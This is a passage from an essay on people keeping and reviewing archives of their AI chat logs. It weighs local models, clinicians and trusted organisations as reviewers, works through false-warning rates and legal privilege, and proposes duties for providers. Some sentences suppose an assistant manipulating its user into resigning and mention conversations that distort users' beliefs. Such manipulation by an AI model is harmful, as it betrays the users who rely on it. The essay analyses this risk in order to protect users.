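An AI model that runs on the owner's computer could read the whole archive without sending it anywhere, much as Helmit's app does with children's social media data. But many of its warnings about rare problems would be false. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations could seriously distort the user's beliefs, which is slightly more than Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's logs. An archive of 2,000 conversations would contain two. A model that caught both but wrongly flagged 2% of the others would produce 42 warnings, 40 of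 them false.

Those warnings would also influence the owner. If the model concluded that assistant A had manipulated the owner into resigning, the owner might abandon a good decision or lose trust in an assistant that had helped them. Many models that people can run at home also come from the companies whose assistants the models would be judging.

The owner can limit this influence by asking the model to find relevant passages rather than interpret them. For example, it could list every reply that mentions resigning, with its date and the surrounding messages. The owner could then run another developer's model over the same archive and check where the two results differ. The record should also include the models' output, because a later reader may need to know what the owner read about their own history.

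A clinician is the best reader for someone in distress because they can ask what was happening in the person's life, notice signs of illness and offer help. They won't have 73 hours to read the whole record, so the owner or a local program would have to choose extracts. Professional confidentiality stops the clinician from gossiping, but it may not keep the transcripts out of court. Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he gave them to his lawyers, and an American court might treat old chats given to a therapist the same way.

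A trusted organisation, such as a university clinic or a consumer group, could employ people who learn to recognise patterns across many records, but it would attract thieves and court orders if it kept the archives. It could avoid much of this risk by sending its software to the owner's computer, as PORT does, and receiving only the extracts that the owner approves.

### What providers should do instead

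Providers can reduce many of these burdens far more easily than individuals can. An engineering team could add a filter like Selective Memory to a provider's export page once, and users would not have to install Python. Slachmuijlder asks for this, and CDT describes its tool as a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act. Providers could also encrypt export files before users download them, and show the source of each memory so that users could find planted entries.

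AI providers could also protect the original conversations better. The Cross-Border Data Forum summarises a study of five AI platforms' policies, which found that most platforms train on consumer chats by default and let staff read some of them. The study proposes a "Sealed Mode" with stronger protection for sensitive conversations. This would be more useful to someone facing abuse than any personal archive, if it also hid the conversations from other people who use the device.

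Companies can currently point to the terms that users accepted. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the plaintiff had agreed to terms saying the company might disclose prompts to third parties. Few people read such terms closely, so this kind of consent is a poor reason to make users responsible for the risks.

Such duties would not produce a combined record, but providers could do most of the routine work of securing, filtering and delivering the data. The owner would still have to decide whether to combine the files, who may read them and when to delete them. For some people, including those who live with someone they fear, the right decision will be to keep no record.
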